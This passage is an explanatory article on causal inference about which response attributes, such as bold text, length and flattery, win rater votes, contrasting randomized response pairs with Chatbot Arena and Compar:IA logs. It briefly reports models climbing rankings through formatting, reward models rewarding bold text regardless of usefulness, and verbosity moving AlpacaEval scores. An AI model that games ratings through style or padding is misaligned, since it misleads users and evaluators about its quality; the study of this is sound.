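# Finding out what raters reward: designed response pairs compared with mined preference logs

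## Two ways to learn what raters reward

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgments, and also use these judgments to rank them. A person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same prompt and says which one is better. This judgment is called a pairwise vote. The vote does not record the rater's reasons. A response may win because it is right, because it is longer, or because it flatters the user. Describable properties of a response, such as its length, tone or use of bold text, are called its attributes.

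Researchers have two main ways of finding out which attributes cause a response to win. They can run an experiment in which they write versions of a response that differ in a chosen attribute, show them to raters at random and count the votes. Or they can analyse votes that people have already cast.

### Where the votes come from and where they go

The best-known public source of votes is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Each comparison is called a battle, and the stored record of battles is called an arena log. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks about pairs because it is hard to get so many users to apply the same grading scale, whereas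 anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. In June 2026, Angelopoulos put the total at more than 82 million in the company's announcement, *$100M in eight months*.

Other votes come from raters that developers recruit, and these groups can be very small. Chiang and colleagues count about 339,000 conversations from 143 people in a public Anthropic dataset.

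In training, votes are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect votes and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of raters. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and Lambert describes the part it dominates as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

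If raters lean towards bold text, the reward model learns to score it higher and the language model learns to produce more of it, whether or not this helps users. A model can also climb the rankings by changing its layout. The votes affect products too, since Arena shares some of its users' feedback with model developers and tests their unreleased models on its site, according to its *How It Works*. A developer who knows how many votes bold text wins by itself can decide whether to discount it or to give users what they seem to like.

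### One question, two kinds of data

An analyst can use an arena log to study whether bold text wins votes. Each row holds a prompt, two models, their responses and a vote, so the analyst can count the bold phrases in each response and check whether the one with more of them tends to win. The data are easy to get, and the voters are real users asking their own questions. But nobody assigned the bold text, so responses with more of it may also differ in other ways that affect the vote.

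An invented case shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that a strong model puts bold text in 80% of its answers and a weak model in 20%, that raters choose the strong model 70% of the time, and that bold text makes no difference to any of them. In 1,000 battles between the two, one would expect roughly this:

| Which answer has bold text | Battles | Wins for the bold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model's | 640 | 448 |
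| Only the weak model's | 40 | 12 |
| Both or neither | 320 | – |

The answer with bold text won 460 (68%) of the 680 battles in which only one answer had it. An analyst who ignored which model wrote each answer would conclude that raters prefer bold text. Arena logs record this information, so the mistake is avoidable. Other mistakes are harder to rule out, because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and may differ in ways that no one has thought to measure.

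The experimental approach starts with responses rather than votes. A researcher takes, say, 500 responses and makes a copy of each with the bold markers removed. Each time a rater compares one of these responses with a rival, software randomly chooses whether to show the bold or the plain version. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the attribute under study. Because the random choice doesn't depend on the answer's quality or on which model wrote it, any difference in win rate beyond chance comes from the bold text. The drawbacks are that the researcher usually has to pay raters, who judge answers to questions they never asked, and has to produce the variants. A ten-line script can remove bold text, but flattery is harder to remove without changing the rest of the response.

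### What it means for an attribute to cause a win

Both methods are meant to estimate the same kind of quantity. Statisticians define it through potential outcomes, a framework that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. For comparison $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if the rater would vote for the response with bold text, and 0 if the rater would vote for its rival. Let $Y_i(0)$ be the corresponding value for the same response without bold text, with the wording, prompt, rival and rater unchanged. The effect of bold text in that comparison is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which is 1 if bold text wins a vote that the response would otherwise have lost, −1 if it loses one that the response would otherwise have won, and 0 if it doesn't change the vote.

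Nobody can observe that difference for a single comparison, because the rater sees only one version of the response. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014), which brought this framework to experiments with many attributes, therefore uses averages. If raters would choose the response in 52% of comparisons with bold text and in 48% without it, the average effect of bold text is 4 percentage points. Random assignment lets an experimenter estimate both percentages directly, while an analyst of logs needs further assumptions about why some responses have bold text and others don't.

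The definition also requires a decision about exactly how the response changes, which is easy to overlook. Removing bold text is clear enough, but an editor could shorten a response by cutting the examples, the caveats or the repetition, and raters might well care which. Length has no single effect until someone specifies how the text gets shorter. This is as true of a regression on arena votes as of an experiment, although the experimenter is more likely to notice because they have to write the short version.

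### The Bradley–Terry model

Arenas turn votes into rankings with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers A's answer to B's, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of models A and B, and $e$ is about 2.718. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.5 gives the leader a 62% chance. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes them rescaled to the system used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points gives the leader odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

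The formula takes the opponent into account, whereas averaging each model's win rate, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls the naive approach, would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Another reason to use the formula, according to Arena's *FAQ*, is that it can easily be extended to include other features of a battle. For example, an analyst can add a term to the score difference for how much the two responses differ in bold text, then read the effect from that term's coefficient. Including such attributes in the regression is called style control.

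*Does style matter?*, an analysis by LMSYS, the group that started the arena, did this for bold text, lists, headers and length. The coefficient for bold text was 0.056 when the regression included only the three kinds of formatting, and fell to 0.019 when it also included length. In an evenly matched battle, these coefficients correspond to differences of about 1.4 and 0.5 percentage points in the chance of winning for each unit of the normalized difference in bold text. Adding one variable removed two thirds of a small effect, and we can't tell from the log alone how adding another would change it. LMSYS described the analysis as observational and said they hoped to run randomized trials.

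Reward models commonly use the same formula, but with different competitors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the players in an arena are models, whereas in reward modelling each player is a prompt together with one response. A model in an arena takes part in thousands of comparisons, but a single response may appear in only one, so its score has to come from features, such as bold text, that it shares with other responses that won or lost.

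### The average marginal component effect

An experimenter need not stop at bold text. A conjoint experiment randomizes several attributes of each option at once and asks people to choose between the options, so that one study of chatbot responses could vary bold text, length and tone together. Its usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, write it compactly:

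$$\tau = E_{A_{-j} \sim \pi_{-j}}\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right]$$

The letter $j$ marks the attribute under study, here bold text. Its level of interest is $\ell$ (bold text present) and its reference level is $\ell_0$ (absent). $A_{-j}$ stands for all the other attributes, such as length and tone, and $\pi_{-j}$ for the distribution they are drawn from. $\bar{Y}$ is the probability that raters choose a response with the attributes in the brackets, averaged over raters and rival responses. $E$ is the average over $\pi_{-j}$, and $\tau$ is the AMCE. A $\tau$ of 0.04 means that adding bold text raises a response's chance of winning by 4 percentage points on average.

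If the researcher randomizes every attribute independently, they can estimate the effect of bold text by taking the share of responses with bold text that raters chose and subtracting the share of those without it.

The AMCE is easy to misread because it averages over all rivals, including those that share the feature. Suppose that raters prefer bold text to plain text in 54% of direct comparisons, and that half of all responses in the experiment have bold text. A bold response is then paired with a plain one half the time and wins 54% of those comparisons. The other half of the time it is paired with another bold one and wins 50%, so it wins 52% overall. By the same calculation, a plain response wins 48%. The AMCE is therefore 4 points, although the gap in direct comparisons is 8. Comparing an AMCE with a head-to-head win rate or a Bradley–Terry coefficient requires converting one into the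 other first.

An attribute's AMCE also depends on the mix of other attributes it appears with. In an example from Hainmueller and colleagues, being rich may help a conservative political candidate and hurt a liberal one, so the average effect of wealth depends on how many of each there are. Similarly, if bold text adds 8 points to long answers and nothing to short ones, its AMCE is 4 points when half the answers are long and 7.2 when nine in ten are. An analyst can reweight the results to a more realistic mix if the experiment included every combination in that mix.

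### Where the two methods came from

R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published early theory of conjoint analysis in 1964, in mathematical psychology. The economist Kelvin Lancaster contributed the idea that buyers get value from a product's combination of attributes rather than from the product itself. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the method to marketing in 1971, and *Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) credits Green and V. Srinivasan with making it standard. Early studies asked people to rate full product descriptions one at a time, which isn't how people usually shop. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth proposed a version in which people choose one product among several, the form closest to a vote between two responses.

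Marketing researchers and economists mostly started from a model of how people decide and fitted it to the answers. Hainmueller and colleagues wanted estimates that would hold however people decide. They were also unhappy with ordinary survey experiments. In one prominent study of attitudes to immigration, the researchers had changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so no one could tell which had moved opinion. Randomizing each attribute separately solves this but creates a vast number of combinations. In their own experiment on presidential candidates, 311 people each compared six pairs of candidates with eight attributes. Respondents saw at most 3,732 of the 186,624 possible candidates. That was far too few to estimate the appeal of each complete candidate, but enough to estimate the average effect of a single attribute, which is what the AMCE measures.

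Some researchers now want to replace human respondents with language models. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) reran six published conjoint studies with models as the respondents. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but were poor at estimating its size and the differences between groups of people. The study tested mostly older, cheaper models, so its results may not apply to the best current ones, but they give little reason to replace real raters with simulated ones.

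The analysis of logs has a shorter history and developed as votes became available. Arena operators first used votes to rank models and then, with style control, to study attributes. Others worked from preference datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derived readable principles from existing votes, and *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) had people score Chatbot Arena answers on a list of attributes and compared the winners with the losers. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promises to release, from July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard along with the models' identities. But a record of which model beat which can't be used to count features such as bold text, and Arena does not release full conversation logs. Outside analysts therefore depend on smaller releases that include the responses or, like the file that LMSYS published with its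 analysis, counts of their style elements.

### Choices, scores and considered judgments

Conjoint experiments and arena logs both concern what raters choose. People often shift from that question to what a reward model scores highly, which is far easier to measure. A researcher can add bold text to a thousand responses and have the reward model rescore them within minutes, but the result describes that reward model rather than the raters. Lambert calls reward models proxies for the true objective, and a proxy may give bold text more weight than raters do, or may have learned to favor it because of an accident in the training data.

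Neither a preference log nor a conjoint experiment records what raters would endorse on reflection, and even a perfectly estimated AMCE would not reveal it. Someone may vote for the bold answer at a glance and then, if asked, say that bold text ought not to count. There is some evidence on a weaker question, whether raters repeat their own votes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". With only ten people, these percentages are rough, and a rater can repeat a vote out of habit as well as conviction. Still, if about a third of votes change after three days, it is hard to treat any single vote as a considered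 judgment.

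## What must hold before an estimate is causal

Researchers can use any set of votes to estimate how much raters reward bold text, but whether the estimate is causal depends on how the votes came about. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a given kind of data determines a causal effect. If they fail, ten million more votes only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Researchers can guarantee some of these assumptions by design and test others, but they have to argue for the rest.

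### The assumptions of a conjoint experiment

Hainmueller and colleagues based the AMCE on three assumptions. Respondents' choices must be stable and must not carry over from one task to the next, the order of the two options must not affect their choices, and the researcher must randomize the attributes. *Newsalyze* (2021), which tested ways of alerting readers to bias in news articles, is one of the later conjoint studies that repeat these assumptions.

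Stability means that a rater would cast the same vote on the same two responses whatever they had judged before. If raters tire of bold text after three heavily bolded answers, their fourth vote depends on the first three tasks, and the potential outcome $Y_i(1)$ no longer has a single value. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) proposes a randomization test for this. Roughly, the researcher keeps the votes fixed, redraws the attributes of each preceding comparison using the experiment's own random procedure, and recalculates how well the preceding comparison predicts the current vote. If it predicts the vote better in the real data than in nearly all of a thousand redraws, earlier tasks are affecting later votes.

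The test covers only the previous task, on the reasoning that the latest comparison should matter most. Arena votes suggest that slower changes matter too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. But the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and within each month, votes cast after at least ten earlier ones were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". The choice between the two answers was steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the change over seven months.

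An experimenter should trust forced choices more than judgments of whether an answer is acceptable, and should collect votes on all versions over the same period so that any drift affects them equally. Some carryover between tasks is tolerable. *Newsalyze* found a weak effect of earlier tasks, as expected in a study meant to teach readers to notice bias, and adjusted for it by including each task's position in the sequence in the analysis.

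The test for position is similar. The researcher swaps left and right at random in the data, flips the recorded vote to match, and checks whether the results change. If software already randomized the sides, a general preference for the left-hand response cannot favour the bold version over the plain one, because each appears there equally often. Counting wins by position is a weaker check than it looks. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the response labelled A won 49.94% of decisive votes in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. But the paper also describes the released data as balanced by construction, so the figure may reveal little about the raters.

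Randomization is the assumption that the researcher controls. If the other conditions hold too, the simple difference in win rates estimates the AMCE even when raters' preferences aren't additive, as Molitor and colleagues point out. For example, if bold text helps long answers and hurts short ones, the difference still estimates its average effect correctly. To check that the software randomized correctly, a researcher can tabulate each attribute against the others and against the raters' characteristics. Any association should be no larger than chance would produce. *Newsalyze* compared the frequencies of demographic groups and ran a Shapiro–Wilk test, but that test checks whether data follow a normal distribution, which has little to do with whether the assignment was random.

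### The assumptions behind an analysis of logs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what a preference log must satisfy. Write $x$ for a prompt, $r$ and $r'$ for two responses, and $V(x; r, r')$ for the vote that a rater would cast on them, with 1 meaning a vote for $r$. Let $X$, $R$ and $R'$ stand for the prompt and responses that the rater actually saw, and $V$ for the vote in the log. Their conditions are:

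- Consistency: $V = V(X; R, R')$. The recorded vote is the one that the rater would cast on exactly this prompt and these responses.
- No unmeasured confounding: $V(x; r, r')$ is statistically independent of $(X, R, R')$. How raters would vote on a given pair has no connection with which pair they happened to see.
- Overlap, also known as positivity: $0 < P(X = x, R = r, R' = r') < 1$. Every combination that the analyst wants to compare had some chance of appearing.

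Together they give

$$E[V(x; r, r')] = E[V \mid X = x, R = r, R' = r']$$

The left side is what the average vote would be if every rater had judged this pair, which nobody observes. The right side is the average among those who did judge it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an analyst with data from several settings can sometimes rely on weaker ones.

Consistency is easy to break while preparing the data. Compar:IA users can keep chatting after they vote, and they did so in 11.2% of the battles that Zilinskas and colleagues kept. Counting the bold phrases in the whole conversation would attribute some votes to text that the rater had not yet seen, so the researchers cut each conversation off at the vote. Consistency also fails when one label covers different changes, as "longer" can. The best check is to read a sample of battles at each level of the attribute.

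The condition on confounding partly concerns who votes, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say earlier work had missed. In an arena, the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt. In their example of a population of medical experts and laypeople, the experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than laypeople do.

Some invented numbers show what this does. Say that experts are 20% of users and prefer the more technical of two answers 70% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. If all users judged a random sample of battles, the technical answer would win 46%. But experts' questions are the ones that tend to produce technical answers, so suppose that experts cast half the votes in battles where one answer is clearly more technical than the other. In the log, the technical answer wins 55%. An analyst would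 report that users like jargon when most of them don't. Controlling for the models does not help, and neither does comparing answers to the same prompt, since every battle already does that. What would help is knowing who the experts are, estimating the effect in each group and reweighting. (The 55% is a perfectly good answer to a narrower question, how jargon fares among the people who currently get it.)

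Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated what happens when users' objectives are tied to the type of prompt they judge. They started with an Anthropic preference dataset in which people judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another, quite different set. Using a version with synthetic labels for both objectives on every pair, they varied how often a user's objective matched the prompt type. When it always matched, all three kinds of reward model they trained scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as mismatched cases were added to the training data. These models predicted synthetic labels rather than real raters' votes, but a regression on a preference log would have the same problem, because if nobody concerned with helpfulness ever judged a harmful prompt, the log contains no information about how they would judge one.

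No test can establish that a log has no unmeasured confounders, but an analyst can ask how strong one would have to be to explain a result. Chen and colleagues did this for the rise in "both are bad" votes, which might have come from harder prompts. Controlling for the prompt and the conversation lowered the monthly trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Using the economist Emily Oster's method, they estimated that unobserved features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the observed ones to account for the whole trend. This estimate assumes that prompts could explain at most roughly 3% of the variation in votes. If they could explain up to 23%, unobserved features that mattered only as much as the observed ones would be enough.

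Overlap is the easiest of the three to examine, because its failures are visible in the data. Complete answers usually need elaboration, so a log may contain almost none that are both complete and brief, and then no regression can separate raters' preference for completeness from their preference for length. Problems begin well before a combination disappears from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated preferences from a fixed formula that combined the two scores. They trained reward models on samples in which the scores were more or less correlated, then tested them on responses where the correlation ran the other way. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated scores and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On responses resembling the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. An analyst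 who checks a model only on held-out comparisons from the same arena would therefore miss the problem.

A more direct check is to estimate, for each response, the probability that it has the attribute given its other features. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recommend plotting these probabilities and looking for values near 0 or 1, which mark responses without a close match in the other group. The analyst can drop these responses or give them less weight, but the estimate then describes only the responses that remain.

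### What arenas randomize

Arena logs are partly experimental, because the site usually chooses the two models. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each public model typically has the same chance of appearing. Arena makes some adjustments, such as giving new or leading models more battles, and reweights battles in its scoring regression to compensate. Other sites give users more control over the pairing. In Compar:IA, 72% of decisive votes come from randomly drawn pairs and 19% from pairs that users picked. Most of the rest come from battles that deliberately match a large model with a small one. A user who picks the pair knows which two models are competing, may recognise their styles, and may have chosen them with a particular task in mind. On the arena described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), one of the two models is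 always the one the user was already talking to, so Scale AI adds a term to its regression for that model's possible advantage.

When the site draws the pair of models at random, the random draw identifies the effect of swapping one model for another. Users who get model S don't differ systematically from those who get model T, and neither do their prompts, so a gap in win rates comes from the models. Randomizing which side each response appears on identifies the effect of position in the same way.

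Neither draw identifies the effect of an attribute such as bold text. The site randomly picks the model, but the model determines whether the response has bold text. Swapping model S for model T changes the amount of bold text along with accuracy, length, tone and everything else that distinguishes the two. Economists sometimes handle such cases by treating the random draw as an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the cause of interest. Here, that would require bold text to be the only difference between models that matters to raters.

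### Where controlling for the model works and where it fails

The obvious remedy is to compare bold and plain answers from the same model. Adding correctness to the earlier invented example shows when this is enough. As before, the strong model, S, uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the weak model, T, in 20%, and raters ignore the bold text. Suppose also that S answers correctly 80% of the time and T 50%, independently of each other. Raters choose the correct answer, or pick one at random with equal probability if both are right or both are wrong.

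If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the chances that the two answers are right, S wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_S - p_T)$$

which here is 65%. If bold text is unrelated to being right, the bolded answer wins about 63% of the battles in which only one is bolded, the same illusion as before. Controlling for the model removes it, since S wins 65% of the time whichever answer has the bold text.

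Now suppose each model uses bold text as often overall as before, but more often in right answers than in wrong ones, perhaps because a model highlights an answer it can produce reliably. S uses bold in 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and T in 35% and 5%. Raters still ignore bold.

| Which answer has bold text | Share of battles | S wins if bold is unrelated to being right | S wins if bold goes with being right |
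|---|---|---|---|
| Only S's | 64% | 65% | 75% |
| Only T's | 4% | 65% | 26% |
| Both | 16% | 65% | 51% |
| Neither | 16% | 65% | 50% |

When only S's answer has bold text, S is right 90% of the time and T about 41%, so S wins about 75% of comparisons. When only T's answer has it, S is right 40% of the time and T 87.5%, so S wins 26%. A Bradley–Terry regression with a term for each model and one for bold text would fit this table closely, but its coefficients would wrongly imply that bold text nearly triples an answer's odds of winning and that S and T are about equally good.

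If the logs included which answers were right, the analyst could look only at battles in which both answers were right, and would find that S wins half of them with or without bold text. Arena logs don't normally include correctness, and it is only one of many things that might accompany formatting. An experimenter who removed the bold markers from a random half of the same answers would find that bold text has no effect.

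In the Compar:IA data, controlling for which model wrote the response cut the association between bold text and winning by more than half. Zilinskas and colleagues decline to call the remaining association causal, because formatting also varies with correctness, refusals and prompt difficulty.

### Raters receive whole texts

Raters see complete responses, never bold text or flattery by itself, and someone then has to describe those responses. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "codebook function" for the rule that turns a text into a value such as "agrees with the user". The attribute is then a latent treatment, which people encounter only as part of a text with many other properties.

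In an experiment that Imai and Nakamura later reanalysed, the political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer collected 1,246 biographies of political candidates from Wikipedia and asked 1,886 voters to rate up to four each, assigned at random, on a scale from 0 to 100. Biographies that mentioned military service tended to score well. But the experiment randomized which biographies voters read, not military service, so the scores could also reflect the candidates' education and family or the biographies' length and detail. Likewise, an arena that draws models at random does not randomize the individual features of their responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite later work by Fong and Grimmer for the point that leaving out features that influence the vote biases the estimates for the features that remain.

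Imai and Nakamura require the texts themselves to satisfy a condition they call separability. Let $t$ be the attribute and $u$ everything else in the text that affects the outcome. Separability requires that the value of $u$ not fix the value of $t$, and that changing $t$ not change $u$. Informally, one must be able to imagine the same text with and without the attribute. Overlap then follows, since both values of $t$ are possible for any $u$.

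Bold text is easy to vary on its own, because removing the markers leaves every word in place. Agreement with the user often can't be varied without also changing accuracy. If a user insists on something false, a response can't endorse the claim and also be accurate about it, so on such prompts agreement has no separate effect to estimate. Worked examples pose a milder problem, since adding one always makes the response longer. A researcher can estimate the effect of an example together with its added length, or of an example that replaces other text, but has to say which.

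Imai and Nakamura suggest checking separability by asking a person or a language model to change the attribute and nothing else. An experimenter has to do this anyway to produce the variants, but rewrites often introduce unintended, off-target changes too. Randomizing which version a rater sees does not remove these changes. If the flattering version is also longer, even an otherwise flawless experiment measures the combined effect of flattery and length.

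A log analyst can't avoid this problem by controlling for the entire text, using the list of numbers with which a language model represents it internally. The full representation already determines whether the text has the attribute, so no two texts share a representation but differ in the attribute, and there is no overlap. Imai and Nakamura instead train a neural network to find a shorter summary that, together with the attribute, is enough to predict the outcome, and adjust for that summary. Their method needs the internal states of an open model that wrote the text or repeated it word for word, so in principle it could handle responses already in a log. It also assumes that respondents were randomly assigned the texts they saw, but arena users write their own prompts, so chance alone doesn't determine which responses they see.

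If an analyst decides what counts as a "warm tone" by reading responses and seeing which ones won, the label on each response depends on how people voted on the others. This violates stability, even in an experiment where raters never influenced one another. It also makes the analyst more likely to mistake noise for an effect. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data, finalizing the codebook on one part and estimating effects on the other.

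### Length as confounder, mediator or sign of information

A confounder influences both the cause under study and the outcome. A mediator is a step through which the cause affects the outcome. Analysts of chatbot votes disagree about whether response length is a confounder or a mediator, even when they run nearly the same regression.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call length a confounding variable in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (the LMSYS analysis, as it appears on Arena's site), though they concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call length an undesirable mediator in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

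Whether length is a confounder depends on which effect one wants to estimate. For the effect of a model, Dubois and colleagues use the better term. Arena draws the model before either answer exists, so length can't have influenced the draw. Length is part of how a model wins or loses. For the effect of bold text, length may well be a confounder, since a question that calls for a long answer often calls for structure too.

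The choice of word determines what a model's score means. Suppose that S beats T by 6 points, and that 3 of those points come from its longer answers. The 6 points are the total effect of using S instead of T, which random pairing is enough to identify. The 3 points that don't come from length are a direct effect, the lead S would keep if both models wrote answers of equal length. A style-controlled score estimates this direct effect and isn't a corrected version of the total. Someone choosing a product may care more about the total, because users will get the long answers.

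AlpacaEval shows how the direct effect is calculated. In this benchmark a version of GPT-4, not a rater, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that can be written as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\, d + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are scores for model and baseline, and $d$ is the difference in length, scaled so that very large gaps count for less. The last term allows some instructions to be harder than others, by amounts that can differ between the two models. Setting $d$ to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length. This adjustment makes the benchmark harder to game. Telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before length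 control, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after.

Estimating a direct effect requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both the length of an answer and its chance of winning. Random pairing does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues identify step-by-step reasoning as a likely confounder, since it makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

Dubois and colleagues deliberately made length control fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. This made every very short answer a bad one, so the regression attributed the losses to length, and length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient brought it down to 12.2%. Models whose answers are very long or very short without such tampering raise a related problem, because they offer few comparisons at equal length.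 *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap in length, and suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing comparisons.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, doubt that length itself explains much of the preference for longer answers. They split the quality of a response into its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it carries, which tends to grow with length. GPT-4, again the judge, preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. But when they repeated the same answer three times, which adds words but no information, it won less than half the time against the original. This counts against the idea that the judge simply rewards more words,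 but it isn't a clean test of length because the repetition also made the answer look broken. Raters might also react differently from GPT-4.

On this reading, the coefficient on length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a style-controlled regression largely reflects how much raters value information. Controlling for length removes part of what makes an answer useful. Zilinskas and colleagues take a similar view of completeness, so they report their results with and without length. The same doubt applies to loading time, which Scale AI also controls for. Users on its site tended to prefer the slower response, possibly because they take a wait as a sign of thought, but slower models may also be giving better answers.

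Adding length to the regression also changes the meaning of the bold coefficient, which then describes bold text among answers of equal length. That is the right comparison if long answers merely tend to have more formatting. It is less clearly right for lists, because turning a paragraph into a list can itself add or remove words, and controlling for length then removes part of the list's effect. A developer who reads the length coefficient as a reward for words and pads every answer assumes that raters don't mind padding. The log can't be used to test that assumption unless it contains padded answers that are otherwise as good as the rest.

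## Estimating the effect of known attributes from arena votes

On Scale AI's comparison site, the left-hand response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other response and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Style control is the usual way to separate the effect of length from the effect of the models that write longer responses. Zilinskas and colleagues document every step of the procedure for the Compar:IA votes.

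### From votes to coefficients

The first step is to rebuild the text each rater had seen when they voted. The Compar:IA release has 641,277 rows, one for each turn of a conversation, and marks the turn at which the user voted. For each battle, Zilinskas and colleagues joined each model's messages up to that turn and summed the token counts over the same turns. They removed the hidden reasoning that some models leave in the stored text, kept only the last vote when a user had voted more than once in a conversation, and dropped ties. That left 137,293 battles. An analyst can also keep ties, as Scale AI does, by counting each one as half a win for each side.

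Next, the analyst measures the attributes. Pattern searches can count bold phrases, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji. Vocabulary variety is harder to measure, because the ratio of different words to total words falls as an answer gets longer and common words recur. Zilinskas and colleagues averaged this ratio over a moving window of 50 tokens, and the result is almost unrelated to length in their data. Analysts usually have a language model label tone, or whether a citation supports a claim. The model's labelling errors tend to pull the coefficient towards zero if they are unrelated to the votes.

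The regression uses differences, meaning the value for response A minus the value for response B. Zilinskas and colleagues divided the raw difference by its standard deviation across battles, so that one unit is a typical gap. LMSYS first divided the difference by the sum of the two values:

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

On this scale, 40 tokens against 20 is a much bigger gap than 520 against 500, which makes sense for length. Oddly, though, one bold phrase against none scores 1, the same as thirty against none. Coefficients from the two schemes aren't comparable.

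The analyst then fits

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $\Delta_f$ is the scaled difference in attribute $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that attribute's coefficient. One more unit of $\Delta_f$ multiplies A's odds of winning by $e^{\gamma_f}$. If that raises the odds by 19%, an even battle goes from 50% to 54.3%.

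Zilinskas and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much chance affects the coefficients. They drew 1,000 samples of battles from the original ones, with replacement, and refitted the model on each. The middle 95% of the estimates for each coefficient forms its interval. They also corrected for testing many attributes at once, since one test in twenty will pass the usual threshold by luck. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05\,k/m$. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. This limits the expected share of false findings to about 5%.

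Finally, the analyst fits each attribute alone and then all of them together, keeping the model terms in every fit, and checks how much the coefficients change.

### Arena's style control

LMSYS brought this method to chatbot votes in August 2024, borrowing from the length control that Dubois and colleagues had built for AlpacaEval. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone. These are the coefficients they published for length, formatting and emoji:

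| Attribute | 2024, formatting only | 2024, formatting and length | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |

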